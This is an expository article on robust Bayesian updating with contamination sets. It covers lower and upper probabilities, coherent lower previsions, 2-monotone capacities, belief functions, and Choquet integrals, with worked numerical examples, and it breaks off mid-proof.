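# Robust Bayesian updating with contaminated priors and likelihoods: lower posteriors, lower predictive densities and Choquet integrals

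## Why replace one prior and one likelihood with sets of them

Robust Bayesian analysis, as James Berger defines it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, studies how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The two inputs are the prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before the data arrive, and the likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each of those values. Nobody can specify either exactly, so a robust Bayesian replaces one or both with a set of distributions, updates on the data, and reports the lowest and highest conclusions the set allows. One popular choice, the contamination set, contains every mixture of a trusted baseline distribution with a small share of any other distribution.

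### Bayes' rule and a running example

Write θ for the unknown parameter, y for the data, π₀(θ) for the density of the baseline prior and L(θ) = f(y | θ) for the baseline likelihood. Bayes' rule gives the classical posterior:

π₀(θ | y) = L(θ) π₀(θ) / m(y), where m(y) = ∫ L(θ) π₀(θ) dθ.

The denominator m(y) is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior. It scales the posterior so that it integrates to 1, and a small value means that the prior and likelihood together made the observed data improbable. To predict a further observation ỹ, the analyst averages its density over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive density:

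f(ỹ | y) = ∫ f(ỹ | θ) π₀(θ | y) dθ.

Suppose that θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, written N(0, 2), and that the analyst observes x = 1 from N(θ, 1). The prior times the likelihood is proportional to exp(−θ²/4 − (1 − θ)²/2). Completing the square turns the exponent into −(3/4)(θ − 2/3)² − 1/6, so the posterior is N(2/3, 2/3). Its central 95% interval is 2/3 ± 1.96 × 0.816, or (−0.93, 2.27).

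The marginal likelihood m(1) comes from the same calculation. Before the data arrive, x has variance 3, of which 2 comes from uncertainty about θ and 1 from noise, so m(1) is the N(0, 3) density at 1, which is e^(−1/6)/√(6π) ≈ 0.195. A second observation has the predictive distribution N(2/3, 5/3), with a 95% interval of (−1.86, 3.20).

### Why neither input is exact

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that N(0, 2) exactly describes the analyst's beliefs about θ. This is a strong assumption, because a prior density fixes a probability for every set of parameter values. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that no one can elicit infinitely many probabilities in the time a real problem allows. Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, add other obstacles, including missing information, limited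 computation and bodies of evidence too complex to analyse.

People can usually supply only a few summary judgements, such as a median and quartiles. The prior N(0, 2) has median 0 and quartiles at ±0.954, and a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, can match all three figures. But the probability that θ > 6 is about 1 in 90,000 under the normal prior and about 1 in 20 under the matching Cauchy. When x = 1, the choice of prior hardly matters, because the posterior mean is 0.67 under the normal and 0.54 under the Cauchy. When x = 6, the posterior means are 4.0 and about 5.6, a gap of roughly two posterior standard deviations. An analyst who had judged only the median and quartiles would have no grounds for preferring either answer.

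The likelihood is no more reliable than the prior. Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, list the usual ways a normal likelihood fails: heavy-tailed noise, corrupted labels, noise whose variance changes from case to case, and a shift in conditions between the data used for fitting and the data to predict. In the running example, the posterior variance is 2/3 whatever the value of x. If a recording error turns a 1 into a 6, the posterior moves to N(4, 2/3), and its width does not reflect the error.

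Collecting more data does not help much either. Jewson notes that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not. If the noise variance in the example is really 4 instead of 1, the posterior standard deviation after n observations is still close to 1/√n, but the sample mean varies around θ with standard deviation 2/√n. The nominal 95% interval then covers the true value in about 67% of repetitions, whether n is 100 or 10,000.

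Robustness research nevertheless started mostly with the prior. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) grants that imprecision in the sampling model typically matters more than imprecision in the prior, but argues that model selection and hypothesis testing deal with it more effectively, and that statisticians see the prior as the weakest link. Jewson gives the simpler reason that only Bayesians have a prior to defend.

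The informal remedy is to rerun the analysis with a few alternatives, as with the Cauchy prior above. This can expose a problem but cannot rule one out, because an alternative that nobody tried may change the answer. In 1986, Berger set a stricter standard, under which an answer is good only if it roughly equals the Bayesian answer for any reasonable sampling model and prior. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) takes this standard as its starting point. Applying it requires a set of reasonable sampling models and priors, and a way to find the smallest and largest answers they produce.

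### Credal sets, lower probabilities and lower previsions

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it contains its limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. For a credal set M and an event A, the lower probability P̲(A) is the smallest probability that any distribution in M gives to A, and the upper probability P̄(A) is the largest. Either function determines the other, since P̄(A) = 1 − P̲(not A).

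A simple set of priors for θ contains every mixture of N(0, 2) and N(1, 2). The event θ > 0 has probability 0.50 under the first prior and 0.76 under the second, so these are its lower and upper probabilities. After observing x = 1 from N(θ, 1), we update every mixture by Bayes' rule. The two original priors become N(2/3, 2/3) and N(1, 2/3), and every other posterior is a mixture of these. The interval for the probability of θ > 0 moves from [0.50, 0.76] to [0.79, 0.89], which is less than half as wide. Updating does not always narrow the interval, and a contamination set is much larger than this one.

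Many questions concern the expected size of a quantity, not just the chance of an event. The lower prevision of a quantity f, also known as its lower expectation, is its smallest expected value over the credal set:

P̲(f) = inf { E_P(f) : P in M }.

The upper prevision P̄(f) is the largest expected value of f. If f equals 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, P̲(f) is the lower probability of A.

Lower previsions also have a betting interpretation, which the statistician Peter Walley developed. In this interpretation, f is a gamble, a bounded reward that depends on an uncertain outcome. The lower prevision is the highest price a person is committed to pay for f (strictly, the person is committed to pay any price below it, but not necessarily that price itself). The upper prevision is the lowest price at which the person is committed to sell. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower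 previsions*, illustrates this with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. If the contestant knows only that the urn has no black balls, the buying price is 5,000 and the selling price is 10,000, and the contestant is not committed to buy or sell at prices in between. If the contestant knows that the urn holds five green balls, four red and one black, both prices are 7,000. An ordinary Bayesian always has a single fair price like this for every gamble.

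Prices of this kind have to fit together. Suppose the same contestant pays 5,000 euros for the prize above and 5,500 for another that pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. The outlay is 10,500, the winnings are at most 10,000, and the contestant loses whatever ball comes out. Walley's requirement of coherence excludes such sure losses. It also demands that no combination of other acceptable deals should imply a higher buying price for a gamble than the stated one. When the gambles form a linear space, coherence comes down to three conditions:

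- P̲(f) is at least the smallest possible value of f.
- P̲(cf) = c P̲(f) for every c > 0.
- P̲(f + g) ≥ P̲(f) + P̲(g).

The last condition would be an equality if there were only one probability. With a set, the distribution that gives f its lowest expectation need not be the one that gives g its lowest, so the lower expectation of f + g can exceed the sum of their separate lower expectations.

The betting definition and the definition by sets are equivalent. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) states that coherent lower previsions correspond one to one with closed convex sets of probabilities. Lower probabilities of events alone carry less information. In Walley's example of a football match, a win is no more probable than not, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. A win therefore has probability between 1/3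 and 1/2, and a draw between 1/4 and 1/2. Consider a gamble that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a draw. Its lower prevision under the original judgements is 0. Someone who kept only the lower and upper probabilities would have to allow a win with probability 1/3 and a draw with probability 1/2, so the gamble's lower prevision would fall to −1/6. Contamination sets avoid this loss of information, which is a large part of their appeal.

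### Two readings of a set of probabilities

Researchers have long disagreed about what a credal set represents. On one view, every problem has an ideal, precise probability model, though perhaps nobody knows it precisely, and the set records how far the analyst has got in specifying it. Caprio and colleagues trace this view, under the name "dogma of ideal precision", to Berger's 1984 work. On the other view, the set completely describes a belief that is itself indeterminate. Its best-known defenders are the philosopher Isaac Levi and Walley. Levi's 1985 paper *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* argues that rational agents often should not regard exactly one probability function as permissible for assessing expected utility. Better introspection would not change this, because declining to name a number can be a considered judgement that the evidence does not support one.

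According to Caprio and colleagues, Walley objects to the ideal of precision because someone who starts from an upper probability has no compelling reason to single out any one distribution beneath it, or any short list of plausible ones. Defenders of the ideal can reply that limited time and introspection adequately explain the imprecision without a new kind of belief.

A choice problem due to Daniel Ellsberg separates the two positions. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires the probability of blue to be below 1/3, and the second requires it to be above 1/3, so no single probability fits both. If the set merely stood for one unknown ideal probability, some member of it should account for both choices, and none does. The Stanford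 Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Katie Steele. The indeterminacy view is less restrictive. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, explains that "strict" and "quasi" Bayesians both require an admissible option to maximise expected utility under some distribution, but only quasi-Bayesians let the distribution vary. Still, the example is weaker evidence than it may look, because some economists attribute the pattern to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds, and some experiments find the pattern to be rarer than its fame suggests.

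The dispute matters little for calculation, since both camps compute the same lower and upper bounds from the same set, but it matters more for choosing the set. As Pericchi puts it, the sensitivity view calls for "a class of reasonable priors" and the indeterminacy view for "a reasonable class of priors". An unrestricted contamination set includes priors that hardly anyone would hold, such as those that put positive probability on a single remote value of θ. These priors are harmless if only the bounds matter, but awkward if each member must be a credible opinion. This is one reason to admit only symmetric or single-peaked contaminations.

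The readings also differ on what to do when the bounds are wide. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, observe that further elicitation can in principle sharpen an unfinished specification but not an indeterminate belief. They are concerned with dilation, in which the probability interval for an event widens whatever the outcome of an observation. More work on the prior can remove dilation under the sensitivity view, but not under the indeterminacy view.

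### How the subject developed

The idea that probabilities might be imprecise is much older than the robust Bayesian programme; Miranda traces it from Keynes through Koopman, Smith, Good and Levi. The statistical work began with Peter Huber's 1973 paper on Choquet capacities, set functions that behave like probabilities but need not be additive. Berger set out the robust Bayesian viewpoint in 1984. Wasserman and Kadane proved the central theorem on updating in 1990. Their paper, *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, bounds the posterior probability of an event over a class of priors and identifies the condition under which the bound is exact. Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its general theory. Researchers in this period usually kept the likelihood fixed, although Lavine and a few others had begun to vary it. Caprio and colleagues extended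 the 1990 theorem to sets of likelihoods in 2023. In 2026, Caprio and a largely different team moved from parameters to predictions. They contaminated both the prior and the likelihood of a random-feature regression, a linear regression on randomly generated nonlinear functions of the inputs, and derived bounds on the density of a new observation.

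## The lower probability of a contamination set

With ε for the share of the contaminating distribution Q, the contamination set around a baseline probability P₀ is

M = { (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q any probability }.

Peter Huber used sets of this form in the 1960s for robust estimation and testing, with Q standing for gross errors in the data. The analyst chooses ε, a number between 0 and 1. Caprio and colleagues (2026) treat it as the analyst's tolerance for a misspecified prior. They suggest that the corresponding weight η for a likelihood can be an upper bound on the fraction of corrupted observations.

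The lower and upper probabilities of an event A follow directly from the definition. The term (1 − ε)P₀(A) is the same for every member of the set, so only εQ(A) varies. If some parameter value lies outside A, Q can put all its mass there, and Q(A) = 0. If some value lies inside A, Q can put all its mass on that value, and Q(A) = 1. Therefore:

- P̲(A) = (1 − ε)P₀(A) for every event except the whole space, which has lower probability 1.
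- P̄(A) = (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε for every event except the empty set, which has upper probability 0.

With the baseline prior N(0, 2) and ε = 0.1, the event θ > 0 has probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The event θ > 6 has baseline probability 0.000011, and its interval runs from 0.00001 to 0.10001. The interval has width ε for every event except the empty set and the whole space. For a remote event, this width is very large relative to the baseline probability. The upper probability of θ > 6 is about 9,000 times its baseline value.

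### The lower probability determines the set

The core of a lower probability P̲ is the set of all probabilities P with P(A) ≥ P̲(A) for every event A. Every member of a contamination set belongs to the core, by the definition of a lower probability. The converse also holds. Take any P in the core, with ε > 0, and define

Q(A) = [P(A) − (1 − ε)P₀(A)] / ε.

Q is never negative, because P(A) is at least (1 − ε)P₀(A). It is additive, because P and P₀ are, and its value on the whole space is (1 − (1 − ε))/ε = 1. So Q is a probability, and since P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, P belongs to the contamination set.

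An analyst who keeps only the lower probabilities of events can therefore reconstruct the whole set, which was impossible in the football example of the previous section.

The core also gives a simple test of membership. A prior with density p belongs to the contamination set if p(θ) ≥ (1 − ε)p₀(θ) at almost every θ. A small ε therefore protects against a small amount of stray probability anywhere, but not against every prior that looks similar to the baseline. With ε = 0.1, the set around N(0, 2) contains N(0, v) for variances v between 2 and 2.47, but no normal prior with a smaller variance. It also contains no normal prior with variance 2 and a different mean, however small the shift, because the ratio of the shifted density to the baseline density falls to zero in one tail. The density of the Cauchy prior with the same quartiles as N(0, 2) falls to 58% of the normal density near θ = ±1.76,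 so this prior belongs to the set only if ε is at least 0.42.

Some authors simplify the formula by using (1 − ε)P₀(A) for the whole space as well. Caprio (2024), in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets*, shows that this does not change the core, since every probability assigns 1 to the whole space. But the simplified function is incoherent in Walley's sense and can give wrong expectations: a constant reward of 1 has lower expectation 1, but the simplified function gives 1 − ε. Caprio argues in an appendix that the two versions give the same integral for a bounded cost, but this is true only if the smallest cost is zero.

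### Capacities and 2-monotonicity

A capacity is a set function that equals 0 on the empty set and 1 on the whole space, and never falls when an event grows. It need not be additive. A lower probability is a capacity, and it is 2-monotone if, for all events A and B,

P̲(A ∪ B) + P̲(A ∩ B) ≥ P̲(A) + P̲(B).

For an ordinary probability, the two sides of the inequality are equal. An upper probability that satisfies the reverse inequality is called 2-alternating.

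To prove that the lower probability of a contamination set is 2-monotone, we first consider the case in which A or B is the whole space. If A, say, is the whole space, then A ∪ B = A and A ∩ B = B, so the two sides of the 2-monotonicity inequality are equal. Now suppose that neither event is the whole space.

If A ∪ B is not the whole space either, all four lower probabilities equal (1 − ε) times the baseline probability. The baseline is additive, so the two sides are again equal.

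If A ∪ B is the whole space, its lower probability is 1, not 1 − ε. The left side is then 1 + (1 − ε)P₀(A ∩ B). Since P₀(A) + P₀(B) = 1 + P₀(A ∩ B), the right side is (1 − ε)(1 + P₀(A ∩ B)), which is smaller by exactly ε. In the running example, θ > 0 and θ ≤ 0 each have lower probability 0.45, for a sum of 0.90, but their union has lower probability 1. The difference of 0.1 is the contaminating mass, which always falls in the union but could fall entirely outside either event.

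The property of 2-monotonicity matters mainly for computation. *Propagation of 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities on an Undirected Graph* (2013) describes it as the weakest property that readily allows simple closed-form calculations. On a finite space, 2-monotone lower probabilities are supermodular functions, which are studied in combinatorial optimisation. Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, use this link to find the member of a credal set with the largest entropy. The number of standard optimisation steps their method needs grows only linearly with the number of outcomes, although earlier authors had called the problem difficult.

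Contamination sets are simple even among the credal sets of 2-monotone lower probabilities. On n outcomes, such a credal set can have as many as n! extreme points, which are the members that are not mixtures of other members. A contamination set has only n, one for each outcome on which Q can put all its mass.

### Why the theory admits finitely additive probabilities

In much of this literature, "any probability Q" includes probabilities that are only finitely additive. Under such a probability, the probabilities of finitely many disjoint events sum to the probability of their union, but those of an infinite sequence of disjoint events may not. For instance, it can assign probability 0 to each natural number and 1 to the set of all natural numbers.

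Finitely additive probabilities are included to make the set compact. In a compact set of probabilities, any infinite sequence of members accumulates at some member of the set, where convergence means that the probability of each event converges. Caprio repeats an example from Walley in which ε = 1 and the outcomes are the natural numbers, so that every probability is allowed. The point masses on 1, 2, 3 and so on form a sequence in this set. Any limit point of the sequence must give probability 0 to each number, because all but one of the point masses do. A countably additive limit point would then give probability 0 to the whole space, which is impossible, but a finitely additive limit point does exist.

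Compactness guarantees that some member of the set attains each lower expectation. Suppose that a gamble pays 1/n when the outcome is the positive integer n. Its expected value is positive under any countably additive Q, but can be arbitrarily close to 0. A finitely additive Q that assigns probability 0 to each integer makes the expected value exactly 0. The lower expectation is the same with or without such members, so including them affects the theorems more than its value. A set and its closure also have the same lower expectations, so only closed sets can correspond one to one with lower previsions. Wasserman and Kadane assume a weakly compact class of priors when they prove that their posterior bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probability is 2-alternating.

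Caprio and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, keep countable additivity and point out that the countably additive core, unlike the finitely additive one, need not be compact and may even be empty. A contamination set with a countably additive baseline contains P₀, so it cannot be empty, but it can fail to be compact. Their example assumes a compact parameter space, which helps if convergence means only that the expectations of continuous functions converge, but not if it means convergence event by event, which is the definition they adopt. Even on the interval from 0 to 1, the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no countably additive limit point in that sense.

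Another solution keeps countable additivity and changes the topology, which determines which sets are closed. Huber and Strassen (1973) showed in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* that if 2-alternating capacities describe two approximately known hypotheses, the best worst-case test between them is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between one fixed pair of distributions. Their theory requires upper probabilities to be continuous along shrinking sequences of closed sets, and contamination on the real line violates this. The closed sets [n, ∞) shrink to the empty set, which has upper probability 0, but each of them has upper probability above ε. This problem does not arise on a compact space, because a shrinking sequence of closed sets with empty intersection reaches the empty set after finitely many steps.

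Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, therefore maps the real line onto a compact space by a one-to-one function that preserves the measurable events. The probabilities don't change, but the continuity condition now holds. Functions continuous on the line may not be continuous in the new topology, which is harmless for Huber and Strassen's test.

### Densities and bounded spikes

Bayes' rule for continuous quantities uses densities, whose lower and upper bounds behave very differently. Let p₀ be the baseline density. At any point θ, some contaminating density is zero, so the smallest density value at θ is (1 − ε)p₀(θ). This function is a subdensity because it integrates to 1 − ε instead of 1. For N(0, 2) with ε = 0.1, it is the bell curve with its peak lowered from 0.282 to 0.254. Integrating it over an event gives the correct lower probability, except for the whole space.

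The contamination set has no finite upper density, because a contaminating density that is uniform on an interval of width w around θ has height 1/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. The upper probability of that interval stays below 1 and approaches ε. The two differ because Q can concentrate near any one point but not near every point at once. If the analyst allows only contaminating densities of height at most M, (1 − ε)p₀ + εM is a finite upper bound on the density. This bound integrates to infinity over the real line, so it is useful at each point but not as a density.

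Caprio and colleagues also represent the bounds with a different density for each event. They reach the lower probability of an event A with a contaminating density that is zero on A, and the upper probability with one that is zero outside A. This works for ordinary events such as intervals. It fails if A is the whole line except one point, because only a point mass at that point gives A zero probability, and a point mass has no density. The lower probability of that event is 1 − ε when point masses are allowed and 1 when every contamination must have a density.

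The lack of an upper density is a more serious problem for the likelihood. Once the analyst has observed y, the likelihood of θ is the density of the data at y. A contaminating distribution with a narrow enough peak at y can make this density arbitrarily large. Updating involves the largest possible marginal likelihood, which would be infinite without a restriction on the contamination.

In 2026 Caprio and colleagues solve the problem with a bounded spike, a contaminating density s_y concentrated near the observed data but with limited height. Their example is a uniform density on a small box centred at y. They use the same spike for every parameter value, so the upper likelihood is

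(1 − η) f(y | θ) + η s_y(y).

Their notation for the spike is the one usually reserved for a point mass, but the formula needs a finite number for s_y(y).

That number depends on the width of the box, which can matter as much as η, so the model is not fully specified unless both are reported. In the running example, with x = 1 and η = 0.05, a spike of width 1 adds 0.05 to the likelihood of every θ. A spike of width 0.1 adds 0.5, which is more than the largest value of the baseline likelihood, 0.40. The effect grows quickly with the amount of data. For ten observations, a box with sides of 0.1 has height 10¹⁰, while the baseline likelihood is at most about 10⁻⁴.

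### Other sets with 2-monotone lower probabilities

The total-variation neighbourhood of P₀ contains every probability that differs from P₀ by at most ε on every event. As Wasserman and Seidenfeld note, its lower probability is max{P₀(A) − ε, 0} and its upper probability is min{P₀(A) + ε, 1}. (The empty set and the whole space again keep the values 0 and 1.) This neighbourhood contains the contamination set with the same ε, because (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ differs from P₀ by ε(Q − P₀), which is at most ε in absolute value on any event. It also contains some priors that the contamination set excludes. With ε = 0.1, for example, the neighbourhood of N(0, 2) includes normal priors with the same variance and means up to about 0.35.

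*Evaluating uncertainty with Vertical Barrier Models* (Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2024) places the contamination and total variation sets in one family. Its lower probabilities have the form bP₀(A) + a, with negative values replaced by 0, where a ≤ 0, b > 0 and a + b lies between 0 and 1. Contamination has a = 0 and b = 1 − ε, and total variation has a = −ε and b = 1. The family also includes the pari-mutuel model, in which a seller of bets raises every fair price by a fixed proportion δ. The table compares the three models for the baseline N(0, 2), with ε or δ equal to 0.1.

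| Model | Lower probability | Upper probability | θ > 0 | θ > 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.9 P₀(A) | 0.9 P₀(A) + 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.00001 to 0.10001 |
| Total variation | max(P₀(A) − 0.1, 0) | min(P₀(A) + 0.1, 1) | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.10001 |
| Pari-mutuel | max(1.1 P₀(A) − 0.1, 0) | min(1.1 P₀(A), 1) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.00001 |

The contamination and pari-mutuel models agree about θ > 0, but the upper probability of θ > 6 is more than 8,000 times as large under contamination. The pari-mutuel model therefore gives almost no protection to someone worried about the tails of the prior.

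A short argument due to Buja proves 2-alternation for total variation and contamination, and it also covers the pari-mutuel model. In each case the upper probability of a non-empty event A is f(P₀(A)) for some concave function f. Since P₀ is additive, P₀(A) and P₀(B) have the same sum as P₀(A ∩ B) and P₀(A ∪ B), and they lie between those two values. For two numbers with a fixed sum, the total of a concave function's values is at least as large when the numbers are closer together. So f(P₀(A)) + f(P₀(B)) is at least f(P₀(A ∩ B)) + f(P₀(A ∪ B)), which is the required inequality. If A ∩ B is empty, its upper probability is 0 instead of f(0), which can only make the right-hand side smaller, so the inequality still holds.

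Belief functions are also 2-monotone lower probabilities. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines them through a random set, which contains the answers compatible with the evidence and has a known distribution. The belief in A is the probability that this set lies inside A. The lower probability of a contamination set is a belief function of this kind. With probability 1 − ε the random set contains a single value drawn from P₀, and with probability ε the evidence is uninformative and the set is the whole space. The set therefore lies inside A with probability (1 − ε)P₀(A), or with probability 1 if A is the whole space.

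Belief functions satisfy inequalities like 2-monotonicity for any number of events, a property called complete monotonicity. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) notes that the vacuous model, which represents complete ignorance, is completely monotone. A contamination set's lower probability is a mixture of P₀ and this model, so it is also completely monotone.

The lower probability of a total variation neighbourhood need not be a belief function. On a finite space, a belief function assigns a non-negative mass to each set of outcomes, and the belief in A is the total mass of the subsets of A. With four equally likely outcomes and a neighbourhood of radius ε = 0.1, single outcomes have lower probability 0.15, pairs 0.40 and triples 0.65. Each single outcome must then have mass 0.15 and each pair 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A triple contains three single outcomes and three pairs,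 whose masses already add up to 0.75, so the triple itself would need mass −0.10.

### A set of coins without 2-monotonicity

Huber and Strassen observed in 1973 that the usual neighbourhoods in robust statistics all lead to 2-alternating capacities. Some other neighbourhoods do not, and Miranda and colleagues cite one based on an L₁ distance, which sums the differences between two probabilities over all events of a finite space.

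A simpler example is two fair coin tosses, where nothing is known about how the tosses depend on each other. Let p be the probability of two heads. Since each toss is fair, two tails also has probability p, and each of the two mixed results has probability 1/2 − p. The credal set contains one distribution for each p from 0 to 1/2.

Let A be heads on the first toss and B heads on the second. Both have probability 0.5 under every member. The event A ∩ B has probability p, with a minimum of 0. The event A ∪ B has probability 1 − p, with a minimum of 0.5. So

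P̲(A ∪ B) + P̲(A ∩ B) = 0.5 + 0 < 0.5 + 0.5 = P̲(A) + P̲(B),

and the lower probability is not 2-monotone. The set is nevertheless equal to its core, because the bounds on A and B force each toss to be fair and leave p free. Lower probabilities can therefore describe a credal set completely without being 2-monotone.

The failure occurs because the two minima need different distributions. The probability of two heads is lowest at p = 0, where the tosses always disagree, and the probability of at least one head is lowest at p = 1/2, where they always agree. In a contamination set, one Q can attain both minima. If A ∪ B is not the whole space, Q puts its mass outside A ∪ B, and therefore outside A ∩ B. If A ∪ B is the whole space, its probability is 1 under every member, and Q only has to put its mass outside A ∩ B. On a finite space, a coherent lower probability is 2-monotone if and only if,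 whenever one event contains another, a single member of the core gives both events their lowest probabilities.

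## Computing lower expectations with the Choquet integral

A lower expectation is the minimum expectation over a credal set. A contamination set has infinitely many members, so searching it member by member is rarely practical. The Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953, avoids this search by using only the lower probabilities of events. It equals the lower expectation if those lower probabilities are 2-monotone, as they are for every contamination set.

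### Adding up level sets

The usual way to find an expected value is to multiply each value of f by its probability and add the products. If f is never negative, one can also add up the probability that f reaches each level t:

E(f) = ∫₀^∞ P(f ≥ t) dt.

Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, obtains the Choquet integral from this formula by putting a capacity ν in place of the probability P:

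(C)∫ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ t) dt.

The event f ≥ t, a level set of f, shrinks as t rises, so ν(f ≥ t) never increases with t, and the right-hand side is an ordinary Riemann integral.

In an example with three states, the baseline probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the contamination share ε is 0.1, and the reward f is 1, 4 and 10, respectively. The level set changes only when t passes one of the rewards, so the integral is a sum of three layers.

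| Levels t | Level set | Height of layer | Lower probability | Height × lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | all three states | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 4 | states 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 4 to 10 | state 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 1.08 |

The lower expectation is 3.43, compared with a classical expected value of 0.5 + 1.2 + 2 = 3.7. Replacing the lower probabilities with the upper probabilities 1, 0.55 and 0.28 gives an upper expectation of 1 + 1.65 + 1.68 = 4.33.

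A bounded function that takes negative values needs one more step. Adding a constant k to f adds k to its Choquet integral, a property that *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) lists as constant additivity. One can therefore raise f until its smallest value is 0, integrate, and subtract the constant again. The result is a formula for any bounded f:

(C)∫ f dν = inf f + ∫ ν(f ≥ t) dt, with t running from inf f to sup f.

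Integrating the gains and the losses separately with the same capacity and taking the difference gives a different answer from the general formula. For example, take a bet that loses 1 if θ > 0, with the baseline N(0, 2) and ε = 0.1. Its lower expectation is minus the upper probability of θ > 0, or −0.55. The general formula gives the same value, −1 + 0.45 = −0.55, whereas the separate calculation applies the lower probability to the loss and gives −0.45. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) states the separate version as its definition, but its proofs use the correct formula for bounded functions.

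### Closed forms for contamination sets

For a contamination set, the integral reduces to two familiar quantities. At any level t above inf f, some outcome has f < t, so the level set is not the whole space and its lower probability is (1 − ε)P₀(f ≥ t). The integral of P₀(f ≥ t) from inf f to sup f is E₀(f) − inf f, where E₀ is the baseline expectation. Therefore:

- P̲(f) = inf f + (1 − ε)(E₀(f) − inf f) = (1 − ε)E₀(f) + ε inf f.
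- P̄(f) = (1 − ε)E₀(f) + ε sup f, by the same argument with upper probabilities.

In the three-state case, these formulas give 3.33 + 0.1 = 3.43 and 3.33 + 1 = 4.33.

The same result follows from the definition of the set, because the worst Q puts all its mass where f is smallest, or arbitrarily close to its infimum. It also follows from Martin's observation that, on a finite space, the Choquet integral of f for a belief function is the expected minimum of f over a random set. For a contamination set, the random set is either a single draw from P₀ or the whole space, so the expectation is again (1 − ε)E₀(f) + ε inf f. Walley calls this functional the linear-vacuous mixture. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) derives its coherence from the fact that a mixture of two coherent lower previsions is coherent.

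Subtracting the closed form for the lower expectation from that for the upper gives a gap of ε(sup f − inf f), which Chau and colleagues also derive. This gap does not depend on the baseline. In the running example, the likelihood of θ after observing x = 1 lies between 0 and 0.399 and has baseline expectation m(1) = 0.195. Its lower and upper expectations over the contaminated priors are 0.175 and 0.215, which bound the marginal likelihood in the robust version of Bayes' theorem.

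The parameter θ itself is unbounded, so the bounds on its prior mean depend on where the analyst cuts it off. If the analyst cuts θ off at −10 and 10, the baseline mean is 0 by symmetry and the bounds are −1 and 1. With cut-offs at −100 and 100, the bounds are −10 and 10, and with no cut-off they are infinite for any ε > 0. A contamination set can therefore give informative bounds on the probability that θ > 0 but none on the prior mean of θ.

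### The cost of giving the whole space probability 1 − ε

The simplified formula of the previous section gives even the whole space lower probability 1 − ε. Every layer of the integral therefore has weight (1 − ε)P₀(f ≥ t), including the layer between 0 and inf f, where the level set is the whole space. For a non-negative f, the integral is then (1 − ε)E₀(f), which omits the term ε inf f. In the three-state case, the bottom layer contributes 0.9 instead of 1, and the total is 3.33, which is lower than the expected reward under any member of the contamination set.

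The missing term can change decisions as well as computed values. Caprio uses the simplified function to study optimal transport, which seeks the lowest-cost map that carries one distribution onto another. He concludes that the problem for two contamination sets has the same solution as the classical problem for their baselines. But the smallest cost, inf f, depends on the map, so ε inf f is not a constant. Suppose there are two equally likely starting points and two possible maps. The first map costs 0 from one point and 3 from the other, and the second costs 1.45 from either point. The second map has the smaller classical expected cost, 1.45 against 1.5. With ε = 0.1, however, the lower expectation of the cost is 1.35 for the first map and 1.45 for the second, so the order is reversed.

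In 2026 Caprio and colleagues applied the simplification to normal densities, treated as functions of the regression coefficients. These densities approach 0 as the coefficients move away from the data, so the term the simplification omits is zero.

### Why the integral equals the lower expectation

These calculations use a theorem that holds for any 2-monotone lower probability P̲, including that of a contamination set. For every bounded f, the Choquet integral with respect to P̲ equals the smallest expected value of f over the core. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, credit Walley with the result for lower probabilities defined on all events. They extend it to lower probabilities defined on a smaller collection of events that contains the empty set and the whole space and is closed under unions and intersections.

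The Choquet integral is never above the lower expectation, even without 2-monotonicity. If P belongs to the core, P(f ≥ t) is at least P̲(f ≥ t) at every level t. Integrating over t shows that E_P(f) is at least the Choquet integral. Since this holds for every P in the core, it also holds for the lower expectation. Chau and colleagues give this argument, whereas Caprio's transport paper reverses the inequality for general sets.

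For equality, one member of the core has to give every level set its lower probability at the same time. On a finite space we can construct it. Number the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ from the highest value of f to the lowest, let Sₖ be the set of the first k outcomes, with S₀ empty, and define

p(xₖ) = P̲(Sₖ) − P̲(Sₖ₋₁).

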